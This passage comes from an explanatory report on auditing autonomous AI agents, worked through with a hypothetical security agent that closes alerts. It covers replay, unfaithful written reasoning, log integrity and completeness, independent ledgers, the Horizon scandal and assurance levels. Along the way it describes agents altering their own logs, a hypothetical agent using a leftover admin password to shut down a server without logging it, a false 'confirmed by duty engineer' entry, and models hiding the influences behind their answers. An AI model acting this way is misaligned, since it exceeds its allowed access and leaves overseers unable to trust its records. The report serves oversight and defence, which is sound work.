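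*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes this approach. It records everything that could vary, treats the model's answer as the only part that can't be guaranteed to repeat, and reports how often the replayed actions match the original. The auditor could run alert 20417 a hundred times with each prompt, using the stored calendar entry. If the system closes the alert 96 times with prompt 12 and 40 times with prompt 11, the prompt probably affected the decision. If the counts are 96 and 94, it probably didn't. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* adds that the auditor should first measure how much the results vary when nothing is changed, and shouldn't report a difference smaller than that as an effect. If the provider has since withdrawn the model, the rerun will test a different system from the one that made the decision.

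Replay doesn't have to involve the model at all. Seyedkazemi Ardebili distinguishes four modes:

- exact replay runs the same model, software and data again
- semantic replay may use another model, and compares the meaning of the answers
- mocked replay feeds the model's stored answers to the surrounding software
- forensic replay runs nothing, and takes the auditor through the recorded steps

Mocked replay can show whether the harness would again turn the same answer into the same action. In NovaFabric, though, it replaces only the model's answers, not the tools', so the replay still contacts real tools, and only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end. Without safeguards, replaying the isolation of a payroll server could disconnect the server again. NovaFabric blocks tools that can change things unless someone allows them, but it's safer to replay on a machine that can't reach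 the live network. Forensic replay avoids the problem, and it would have been enough to find the cancelled trip.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may omit what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and, if it changes the model's answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In experiments from 2025, reasoning models that had followed a hint often didn't mention it and gave other grounds for the answer.

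Written reasoning still has some value despite the findings from 2025 and 2026. It tends to be more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down the steps. A model can probably close a routine login alert without doing so, and an auditor should therefore expect gaps. If developers penalise a model during training for reasoning that looks bad, it may learn to leave the bad parts out and keep misbehaving. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, so the log doesn't contain what the model wrote.

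Written reasoning is therefore better at raising suspicion than at removing it. If the system had written "close this quickly, the queue is too long", the auditor would have good reason to check other closures from that afternoon. A sensible paragraph about travel is much weaker evidence that the closure was sound.

The auditor can check the reasoning against the rest of the record. "User is travelling" has some support because a calendar search returned "Lisbon" before the system wrote that claim. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has automated a check of this kind, which flags a claim if no tool result came before it. The check would have passed this claim, but it doesn't test whether a claim is true. To find out whether the trip caused the decision, the auditor would have to remove the trip from the stored data and rerun the alert repeatedly. If the system still closes the alert 95 times in 100, the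 trip was probably not the reason.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act lists some of what the logs must contain for remote biometric identification, including the period of each use and the people who verified the result, but it doesn't specify the contents for other systems.

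Article 19 requires providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, to keep the logs they control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, who use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers.

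A system that only defends a company's network is probably not high-risk. The nearest listed use is as a safety component in critical infrastructure, including critical digital infrastructure. Under recital 55, however, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Recitals are part of the Act's preamble and guide its interpretation, but they are not binding. Monitoring and evaluating employees' behaviour is a separate high-risk use, so a company that starts ranking its staff by how suspicious their logins look may need to comply with the rules for high-risk systems.

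Standards bodies are working out the details that the Act leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. A company that follows a European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act only once the standard is finished and the European Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Following an ISO standard doesn't by itself give a company that protection.

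The proposals by Sharif and by Kühlewind and Birkholz have even less standing. Both are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and nobody has to follow it. It lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Sharif's was due to lapse on 29 September 2026, and the other runs until 11 March 2027. Sharif's draft also gives the AI Act's old starting date, so companies shouldn't rely on it for legal deadlines.

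### Storage, personal data and secrecy

The basic log is cheap to store. Sharif recommends keeping each entry under 64 kilobytes. Even if every decision produced ten entries of that size, the security system would add only about two gigabytes a day, or 350 gigabytes in six months. At five megabytes per closure, the data behind the alerts would add 2.7 terabytes over the same period. Most companies can still afford that, and making millions of entries searchable will probably cost them more than the storage.

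A company should keep records of closed alerts for a period based on how long attacks can go unnoticed. If it deleted everything after six months, it would lose the Lisbon entry on 8 March. If the intruder had stayed quiet until April, nobody could then find out why the system had closed the alert. The company should also stop deleting relevant records as soon as an investigation begins.

But these records also contain personal information. This one includes an accountant's location, her travel plans and an attempt to search her mailbox, and a year of such records would detail the daily activities of the whole staff. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing descriptive data instead of raw text where possible, removing sensitive details, and recording who reads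 the logs. They also warn against using the records to justify surveillance of workers. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established which privacy methods would keep the evidence good enough for an audit.

Sharif's solution is to keep raw personal data out of the log and store only hashes. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a copy of the calendar entry matches the original, but only if someone kept a copy. Without one, the auditor has only a string of 64 meaningless characters. Hashing doesn't reliably hide personal data either. The older internet address system has only about four billion addresses, so anyone with a computer can hash them all and look for one that matches a hash in the log.

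Removing secrets such as passwords works better, because an audit rarely needs them. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, NovaFabric removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine harmless decoys alone. NovaFabric also adds a protected note of what it removed and where. The note covers only what the scanner looked for, so a password in an unfamiliar format could still be in the file.

Logs can also help an attacker. Anyone who read the record of alert 20417 would learn that a calendar entry is enough to get an alert about a foreign login closed, and could add a trip to the victim's calendar before the next attempt. The company can reduce this risk by splitting its logs into two stores. The first holds times, version numbers and results, which many people need. The second holds prompts, alert data and reasoning, and only auditors and investigators can open it, under a named account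 and for a stated case.

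## Making sure the records are complete and unaltered

Splitting the logs into two stores limits who can read them. An auditor also needs to know that the entries haven't changed since the system wrote them (integrity) and that the system recorded everything it did (completeness). Engineers have good tools for proving integrity, but those tools do almost nothing to prove completeness. Logs need protection from AI agents as well as from dishonest employees and intruders, because agents that could write to their own logs have altered them in tests.

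### Hashes, signatures and checkpoints

Protecting records usually starts with hashes, which are fingerprints of data. The common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash from data of any length, and changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash.

In a hash chain, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hashing method and hᵢ is the hash of entry i, then

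hᵢ = H(content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that in October someone changes the logged closure of alert 20417 to an escalation. The altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the break. But a person who can edit one entry can usually edit the later ones too. An ordinary computer can recalculate the hashes for a month of 90,000 entries in a few seconds, and the repaired chain will pass the auditor's check.

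A hash chain also leaves its last entry unprotected. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain detected nine of the edits but not the one to the final event, because no later entry contained that event's hash.

Signatures make it harder to repair a chain. The logging software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this entry. But if the security system holds the private key, an intruder who takes over the system can sign anything. The auditor also has to get the public key from somewhere other than the log, or a forger could supply a new key along with the forged entries. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a logging prototype whose verifier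 never relies on a key that arrives with the signature.

A Merkle tree lets an outsider check one entry without seeing the others. If the log has four entries, A, B, C and D, the company hashes each one. It then hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results into a single value called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the company gives the auditor C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with the one the company committed to.

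Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a month of closures,

2¹⁶ = 65,536 < 90,000 < 131,072 = 2¹⁷

so the proof needs 17 hashes of 32 bytes, or 544 bytes. A customer could use it to confirm that the log contains the closure of an alert about their own account, without reading about anyone else's logins.

The proof is reliable only if the root is, since a company that rewrites its log can also calculate a new root. The company therefore has to give another party a copy of the root, called a checkpoint, before any dispute starts. This party could be the external auditor, a timestamping service, or a public blockchain, which is a ledger that many independent computers maintain. If someone alters an entry afterwards, the recalculated root will differ from the one the other party holds.

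Checkpoints can also catch a company that forks its log, keeping two versions and showing one to its insurer and the other to a regulator. Each version has a valid chain, so neither reader alone would notice a problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forks, and only their configuration with outside checkpoints detected them.

An hourly checkpoint still leaves up to an hour of entries unprotected. An intruder who takes over the logging software at 14:50 can rewrite everything since the 14:00 checkpoint. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) also points out that a checkpoint proves only that a record existed by a certain time, not when the event happened. For example, someone can invent a week of entries on Friday morning and have them checkpointed at noon.

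### An action that nobody wrote down

Suppose the security system isolates a server and doesn't log the action. The log still goes from entry 501 to 502 without a gap, because the logging software assigns a number only when it writes an entry. The chain is still intact, every signature is valid, and the root matches the checkpoint.

More cryptography can't fix this. In Zhao's two histories of the same month, only one contains the unlogged isolation, but the logs L₁ and L₂ are identical. Every check described so far is a calculation f that uses only the log, the keys and the roots derived from earlier versions of the log. So

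L₁ = L₂ implies f(L₁) = f(L₂)

for any such check, however sophisticated. Zhao illustrates this with an agent whose signed, chained log verifies and contains three emails, while the mail gateway delivered four.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their recorder's goals. Nian and colleagues propose an integrity scale whose top level is signed entries, and they measure coverage separately. A log could therefore reach the top level even if it omitted half the system's actions.

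When a vendor offers a "tamper-proof audit trail", then, the buyer should ask who else keeps a record of the same actions.

### Horizon

A system can also write a false record, and integrity protection will preserve it. The best-known example is the UK Post Office's Horizon scandal, in which people were harmed because the organisation treated such records as proof.

Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, recorded sales and cash in post office branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters ran most branches as independent contractors, and the Post Office made them pay for shortfalls. When Horizon showed more cash than there was in the till, the Post Office often treated the difference as evidence of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, mostly in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

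Some of the shortfalls didn't exist. In 2015, staff at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, and each further press of the enter key recorded the transfer again. Horizon recorded four transfers in total, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. A hash chain over those four entries would have passed verification. Finding the error required comparing the entries with a record made outside Horizon, such as the paperwork for the one bag of cash.

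In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu employees had been able to insert transactions into those accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. Sub-postmasters had little chance of proving this earlier because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

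In 2010 a court convicted Seema Misra, a pregnant sub-postmistress, of stealing about £74,000 and jailed her. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. Many other people lost their savings, homes or businesses. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the false shortfalls.

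An autonomous security system could put an engineer in a similar position. When it isolated the mail server on 9 September, it wrote "confirmed by duty engineer" in its log. If the company treats that note as proof, the engineer has to disprove a record they didn't write and may not be allowed to see.

### Can a careful reader tell?

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested, on coding agents, whether an experienced auditor or a capable model would notice when something in a record is wrong. An agent's record usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls. The paper calls a record "hearsay" if nothing supports it except the harness that wrote it.

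They first had a language model examine sixteen agent frameworks with public source code for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The model had to cite a file and line for every verdict. It found no such record in any of them. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself. One of these also computed a checksum over its log. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the last.

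They then ran five of the harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. They used Claude Sonnet 5 for 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro for another 140, and GPT-5.5 for 84 runs on three of the harnesses.

One harness, the widely used open-source coding agent SWE-agent, left information out of its records even when nobody had altered them. It accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects them all and prompts the model to send just one. Neither the rejected message nor the rejection appears in the saved record. SWE-agent rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so the record omits no damage, but an auditor can't see what the model first tried to do. Of 365 unaltered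 records, only 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's.

To find out what readers could learn from the records, Dai and colleagues gave the records of the Claude runs to three models, along with the output of the failing test and the final code change. Human volunteers read samples. The readers were good at naming the software fault that the agent had worked on, but much worse at noticing that someone had altered the record:

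| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called a clean record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Human volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 | 37% | 10% |

The figures for alterations come from 115 records, each paired with a copy in which one entry was removed, changed or invented. Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by also flagging almost half of the clean records as altered. Claude was no better at detecting large changes than small ones.

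Without the record, the models named the fault in 17 per cent of runs or fewer when they had only the final code. But Claude named it in 64 per cent of runs with just the test output and the code change, so some of its success didn't depend on the harness's account.

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence corroborated the agent's account. They had to quote the passages they relied on and label each as either the agent's own words or corroboration. A mechanical rule then traced who had written each passage. The share labelled as corroboration was too high by 18 percentage points for Claude, 55 for Gemini and 46 for DeepSeek. If an AI auditor reports that "several sources in the log confirm" an action, those sources may well be the agent's own statements.

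### Twenty-eight false records with valid chains

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a hash chain detects false records when the harness writes them from the start. They added a chain to the record of aider, another open-source coding agent, and modified the software to misreport 28 runs. The chain passed verification in all 28. In 14 runs the software left out the model's first reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, claiming that every test had passed.

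The omissions were also hard for a reader to notice. When asked whether the record was faithful, Claude said no for 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also for 5 of 13 faithful ones. It flagged the invented sentence every time. However, when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted that sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. Most people read a log to find out what happened, so they are more likely to repeat a false entry than to catch it.

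### Keeping a second record

As a remedy, they tested a ledger kept outside the harness. A harness has to contact the model to get its replies, and it has to start programs or change files to get anything done. The test environment recorded both kinds of event in a database that the harness couldn't edit. Software then compared this ledger with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record had been invented or changed.

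This comparison caught all 28 of the false aider records. For a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed the matching rules before the GPT-5.5 runs and gave the software one record at a time, as an auditor would receive it. The software reported 64 of 66 alterations and found no invented or changed entries in the 84 clean records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of the clean records, which was correct because SWE-agent had dropped those calls itself.

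Fixing the rules before the test made a difference. In an earlier test on 115 other altered records, the software found 109 alterations. It flagged only one of the 115 clean originals, but the team had written some of the exceptions after seeing those records. With only the exceptions named beforehand, it would have flagged 37. Most of these false alarms had a harmless cause, which is that the last tool output of a run is never sent back to the model and so doesn't appear in the ledger. A company that starts comparing logs should expect many similar false alarms in the first weeks. It should then base its exceptions on an entry's format, never its wording, because a forger can copy the wording.

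The ledger needs to cover more than the conversation with the model. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failing test results into passing ones before either the model or the record received them. The ledger of model traffic matched the record because both contained the same false results. The list of programs revealed the change, because a failing test program ends with a different exit code from a passing one. This check caught the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to falsify, and it raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

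Giving the models the ledger to read was much less useful than comparing the two accounts mechanically. Adding the ledger changed the models' success at naming the fault in the Claude runs by two points or less. The study didn't test whether the ledger would have helped them find more alterations.

The results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, with five harnesses and one operator. A company's security system would run for months and produce far messier logs. The team made the alterations itself and refined them until a model comparing both copies could no longer reliably pick the altered one, so clumsier forgeries might be easier to spot. Models graded the answers about faults, and human graders were stricter on a sample. Human reviewers did not check the finding about the sixteen frameworks. On other properties in the same audit, they agreed with the model on 26 of 33 judgements,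 just under the team's minimum of 80 per cent.

The method also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To test that, the team retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. A company that uses a provider's model could run the same check if the provider stores the calls. A company that runs its own model would need someone else to keep copies of the calls.

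### Matching three logs for one day

The security system doesn't need a laboratory ledger for its isolations, because the network controller already logs them. Suppose the company also requires a single-use token for every isolation. The authorisation server issues each token and logs it with the name of the program that requested it. The token's number then appears in the security system's own log, the controller's log and the server's log.

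The auditor gets each log directly from the team that keeps it, so that the security system's own team can't filter the others. Software then matches the entries by token number, machine and time, allowing a few seconds for clocks that disagree. It starts once from the system's log, looking for each entry in the other two, and once from each of the others. On 6 October the result is:

| Isolations | System log | Network controller | Authorisation server | Likely explanation |
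|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The isolation happened as logged |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | The command failed, and a suspect machine is still online |
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | The system isolated a machine without logging it |
| 1 | No | Yes | No | A command reached the controller without a token |

An auditor who started only from the system's log would have found 30 isolations, confirmed 29 of them, and missed the last two rows. The unlogged isolation with a token points to the security system, because the authorisation server recorded which program requested the token. The isolation without a token may have come from an engineer's script or an old password that still works. Either way, the controller accepted a command it should have refused, and the network team has to find out how.

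The missing command in the second row needs attention first because the system is operating as if it had cut off a suspect machine, so it probably won't try again.

Closing an alert sends nothing to the network controller, so the 3,000 daily closures need a different independent record. The sensors that raise the alerts can provide one if they keep their own count. Brömme proposes measuring the share of expected events that turn up in the log:

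C = M ÷ N

Here N is the number of events that should be in the log and M is the number of those that are. If the sensors sent 3,041 alerts that day, and the log contains 3,000 closures and 35 escalations, then C = 3,035 ÷ 3,041, or about 0.998. Even with this high ratio, six alerts from one day are missing, and any of them could have been about an intruder. N has to come from the sensors, because if the auditor took it from the system's log, both N and M would omit the six missing alerts and C would be exactly 1.

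The other logs are independent only if the security system can't change them. This needs checking because security software often has broad permissions. If the system can isolate any machine, it can isolate the server that stores the controller's log, and auditors would have nothing to compare with from then on. The company should put both log servers on the list of machines that the system isn't allowed to change or isolate.

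### Actions that leave no second record

Suppose the security system also has an administrator's password for the servers, left over from its installation. It uses the password to shut down a server directly and doesn't log the shutdown. The controller hasn't carried out anything and the authorisation server hasn't issued a token, so the three logs match and the auditor would report no problems that day.

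Comparing logs can reveal only actions that pass through at least one independent recorder, so an auditor can't infer from a perfect match that there were no others. People complain when a server shuts down, but they might never notice that the system copied a file to an outside address or told another agent to do something.

The company has to close the unrecorded routes instead. Dai and colleagues did this by confining each GPT-5.5 run to a closed network whose only exit was the recording software, and no attempt to connect elsewhere succeeded in 84 runs. A company can do something similar by removing the system's spare passwords and blocking all its traffic except through the controller and a logged gateway. The auditor should then test the restriction by trying to reach a test server directly from the system's own account. If that works, the company can claim a complete record only of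 the isolations that went through the controller.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to an outsider which code it is running. Then nobody could secretly replace the gateway with a version that skips the log. They haven't built this, and they acknowledge that it wouldn't guarantee complete records, since someone could steal the key the hardware uses for its proofs.

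### What protection costs

The measured delays are all too short to matter for a system that makes one decision every half minute. The full recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes for each, mostly in tests with synthetic events. If each of the security system's 3,030 daily decisions produced ten entries, the recorder would use about a second and a half of computing time and 16 megabytes of storage a day.

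Nian and colleagues report that the whole Aegis policy check took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, on a path that also produced signed, chained records. One call in a hundred took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Even if every closure and isolation went through such a check, the median delay would add up to only about 25 seconds a day.

Making sure that an entry survives a crash takes longer. A computer normally holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk, and an entry that is still in memory when the power fails is lost. If the system has already acted by then, the log is incomplete although nobody tampered with it. In Beshane's prototype, a signed entry took a median of 0.14 milliseconds without waiting for the disk and 16 milliseconds with waiting. The number of entries it could handle fell from about 27,000 a second to about 240. That would be a serious problem for a busy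 payment service, but the security system can easily wait. It should record what it is about to do, wait for the disk to confirm, and only then isolate the machine.

Outside checkpoints can be almost free. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation a checkpoint needs on a test blockchain. At the prices they assumed, a month of hourly checkpoints (720 in total) would cost about $1.65 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and nearly $5,000 on Ethereum itself. They recommend a public blockchain only for parties who haven't agreed on anyone to trust. A company that already has an external auditor can send the root to the auditor instead.

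A second record also takes up space. In the Hearsay study, the ledger had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and the stored version was 2.78 times their size. The code that records and queries the ledger was only about 230 lines long, plus 15 to 26 lines of rules for each record format.

The largest expense will probably be staff time, which none of these studies measured. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to explain each of the three mismatched isolations and six missing alerts from 6 October, checking that one day's logs will take three hours. Many mismatches will have the same few causes, such as a sensor that sends alerts twice or a clock that runs slow, and the work should shrink as engineers fix them. Until then, engineers will be tempted to add an exception for each awkward case, and one of those exceptions could also hide the one isolation that the system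 did fail to log.

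## Choosing the auditor, the access and the standard

A company choosing an auditor always faces a trade-off, because the people who know the system best also have the most to lose from a bad result. For example, an engineer who has spent three hours explaining mismatched log entries probably knows better than anyone which mismatches are harmful, but will also want the next one to be harmless.

### Three possible auditors

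The company can have its security team review the system's decisions, give the job to an internal audit department, or hire an outside firm.

| Auditor | Independence | Knowledge | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | None, since it wrote the rules and prompts | Knows the sensors, the network and last month's changes | Complete and immediate | Staff time |
| Internal audit | Separate from the team, but on the company's payroll | Knows the company, but often not intrusions or language models | Broad, if the board supports it | Salaries, plus any hired specialists |
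| Outside firm | Separate from the company, which usually still chooses and pays it | Has seen other companies' failures, but must learn this system | Whatever the contract allows | Fees, plus staff time for answering questions |

The company needs the team's own review in any case, because only the team can check yesterday's closures this morning, while an intruder may still be on the network. But the engineer who told the system to accept calendar entries as evidence of travel will probably find the Lisbon entry convincing too. An internal auditor has no attachment to that instruction, and can borrow an intrusion specialist for two weeks if nobody in the department can recognize a stolen account.

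An outside firm is worth its fee mainly when a customer, insurer or regulator has to rely on the result, or when the board doubts that employees can report bad news. Internal auditors are not independent if the head of security can dismiss them or rewrite their draft report, even if the organisation chart shows them as independent.

### What SOC 2 and ISO certificates cover

Many companies already pay outsiders for security assurance. This mostly covers the controls around an AI system's decisions, though managers may assume it covers the decisions themselves.

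A SOC 2 report comes from an independent accounting firm that examines a service company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is always in scope, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and results.

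Suppose a company requires an analyst to re-examine 50 closed alerts every Friday. A Type I report dated 30 June can show that this control was in place and suitable for its purpose. The analyst could stop on 1 July and the report would still be correct. For a Type II report on January to June, the auditor might pick eight of the 26 Fridays and ask for evidence of each review. If the analyst skipped two of those eight, the report will list the exceptions. But if the analyst re-examined a missed attack, found the explanation plausible and agreed with the closure, the control operated as designed and the report will list no exception.

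Adding processing integrity would help a little, because its criteria cover whether processing is complete, valid and accurate. But the accountant would still test the company's controls over accuracy rather than re-judge 90,000 closures.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, including how a company assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and checks its own work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the equivalent for managing AI, and it also requires the company to assess how its AI systems could affect people. A certification body examines the company's documents, then its practice, and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The company chooses what the certificate covers, so a customer should check whether it includes the security system.

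An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor might find that nobody had assessed the risk of letting software close alerts, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might find that engineers can change the prompt without approval. Either finding could help explain why attacks get through, but neither auditor would count them. A company could assess the risk properly, decide that nine missed attacks a month are tolerable, and keep both certificates.

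Accountants also distinguish limited from reasonable assurance, including under ISAE 3000, the standard that sets the preconditions for accepting a job. For limited assurance, the practitioner relies more on questions and comparisons, and reports finding nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers more evidence and gives a positive opinion that the claim is right in all material respects. SOC 2 reports give reasonable assurance.

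If the company claims that it reopened every wrongly closed alert it found within a day of finding the error, a practitioner giving limited assurance might interview analysts and compare monthly totals. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would also trace individual tickets. Neither level of assurance would reveal an attack that nobody in the company had noticed, because the claim doesn't cover it. To learn about missed attacks, the company has to commission an audit of the closures themselves.

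### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Auditors need deeper access at each higher level.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a claim the auditor could make | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
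| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rule | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
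| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods and cryptographic flaws that nobody knows about |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They guess, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Some of the paper's contributors have an interest in more auditing because they work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues do admit that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count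 as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

Similar limits apply to the auditor of a company that only uses a security system, although the levels aren't designed for that case. An auditor who can only send in test alerts could learn which kinds of attack the system tends to close. An auditor with logs, tickets and interviews could examine September's closures and ask why the head of security waived the test on prompt 12. Continuous access would also reveal changes between visits. At every level, someone still has to judge whether the closures were right.

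Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might test the security system in June with prompt 11, and the company might switch to prompt 12 in September. The report would still be accurate about the June system, but customers would be relying on it to judge a different one. The company might also offer its best-run installation for audit while a subsidiary uses an older version with wider permissions.

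The paper proposes that findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. For the security system, these would include the model version, the prompt, the tools and the permissions. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report disclose and justify six things: who the auditor was, the scope, the methods, the resources and access, how the process was protected from interference, and who reviewed the work.

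Scope can limit an audit as much as access does. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The research group MINT Lab reports in its AI governance newsletter that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. The newsletter also describes a proposal by Apollo Research to let outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data and the developer's responses to warning signs. Apollo argues that scheming may appear midway through training and no longer be visible by the time anyone tests the finished model. A company that rents its model can't give an auditor this access, so its auditor must rely on whatever the provider has let others examine.

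### The double-blind pilot

Even a simple test is hard to keep secret. If evaluators send their questions to a developer's API, the developer receives them in plain text, and they may end up in the next model's training data, which would inflate that model's score. Developers rarely give evaluators a copy of the model instead, because it is their most valuable property.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report on a pilot that tried to keep both the questions and the model secret. It used a secure enclave, which is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The intended procedure works as follows:

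1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign statements. Anyone can check the signatures against the manufacturer's certificates.
2. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software and signs the results.
3. The evaluator and the developer each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. They upload nothing unless every hash matches.
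4. Both upload their material and code, and both must approve the code before it runs.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

Step 4 is awkward because the code may also contain trade secrets. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data over a network, so the evaluator can approve hidden code knowing that it can't pass the questions on.

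In the pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Brundage directs, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

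Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says without qualification that Google can't see the questions. The technical report qualifies this claim. Gemini's software uses proprietary functions that the team couldn't replace within the project, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confine it to the approved list, a limitation it knew about and accepted.

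Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and confirm that they got the same hash, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the statement about what the enclave was running. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so AVERI had to trust Google on part of what the enclave was supposed to prove.

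A signed hash also can't show that the model in the enclave is the one Google's customers use. An auditor needs another comparison to check that, such as one using the statistical signatures that Brundage and colleagues suggest at AAL-2.

The method seems practical. Trask and colleagues, citing earlier measurements of the same type of chip, estimate that it adds less than 5 per cent to the computation. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. But according to MINT Lab, AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that such a test is possible but not how Gemini performed.

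A security software vendor could let an auditor test its model on secret attack scenarios in an enclave, so that the vendor couldn't tune the model to them first. This would be useful before a purchase, but it wouldn't show which real alerts the system wrongly closed last month.

### Who chooses and pays

An auditor with excellent access can still choose not to look very hard, especially if the client would prefer that. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator.

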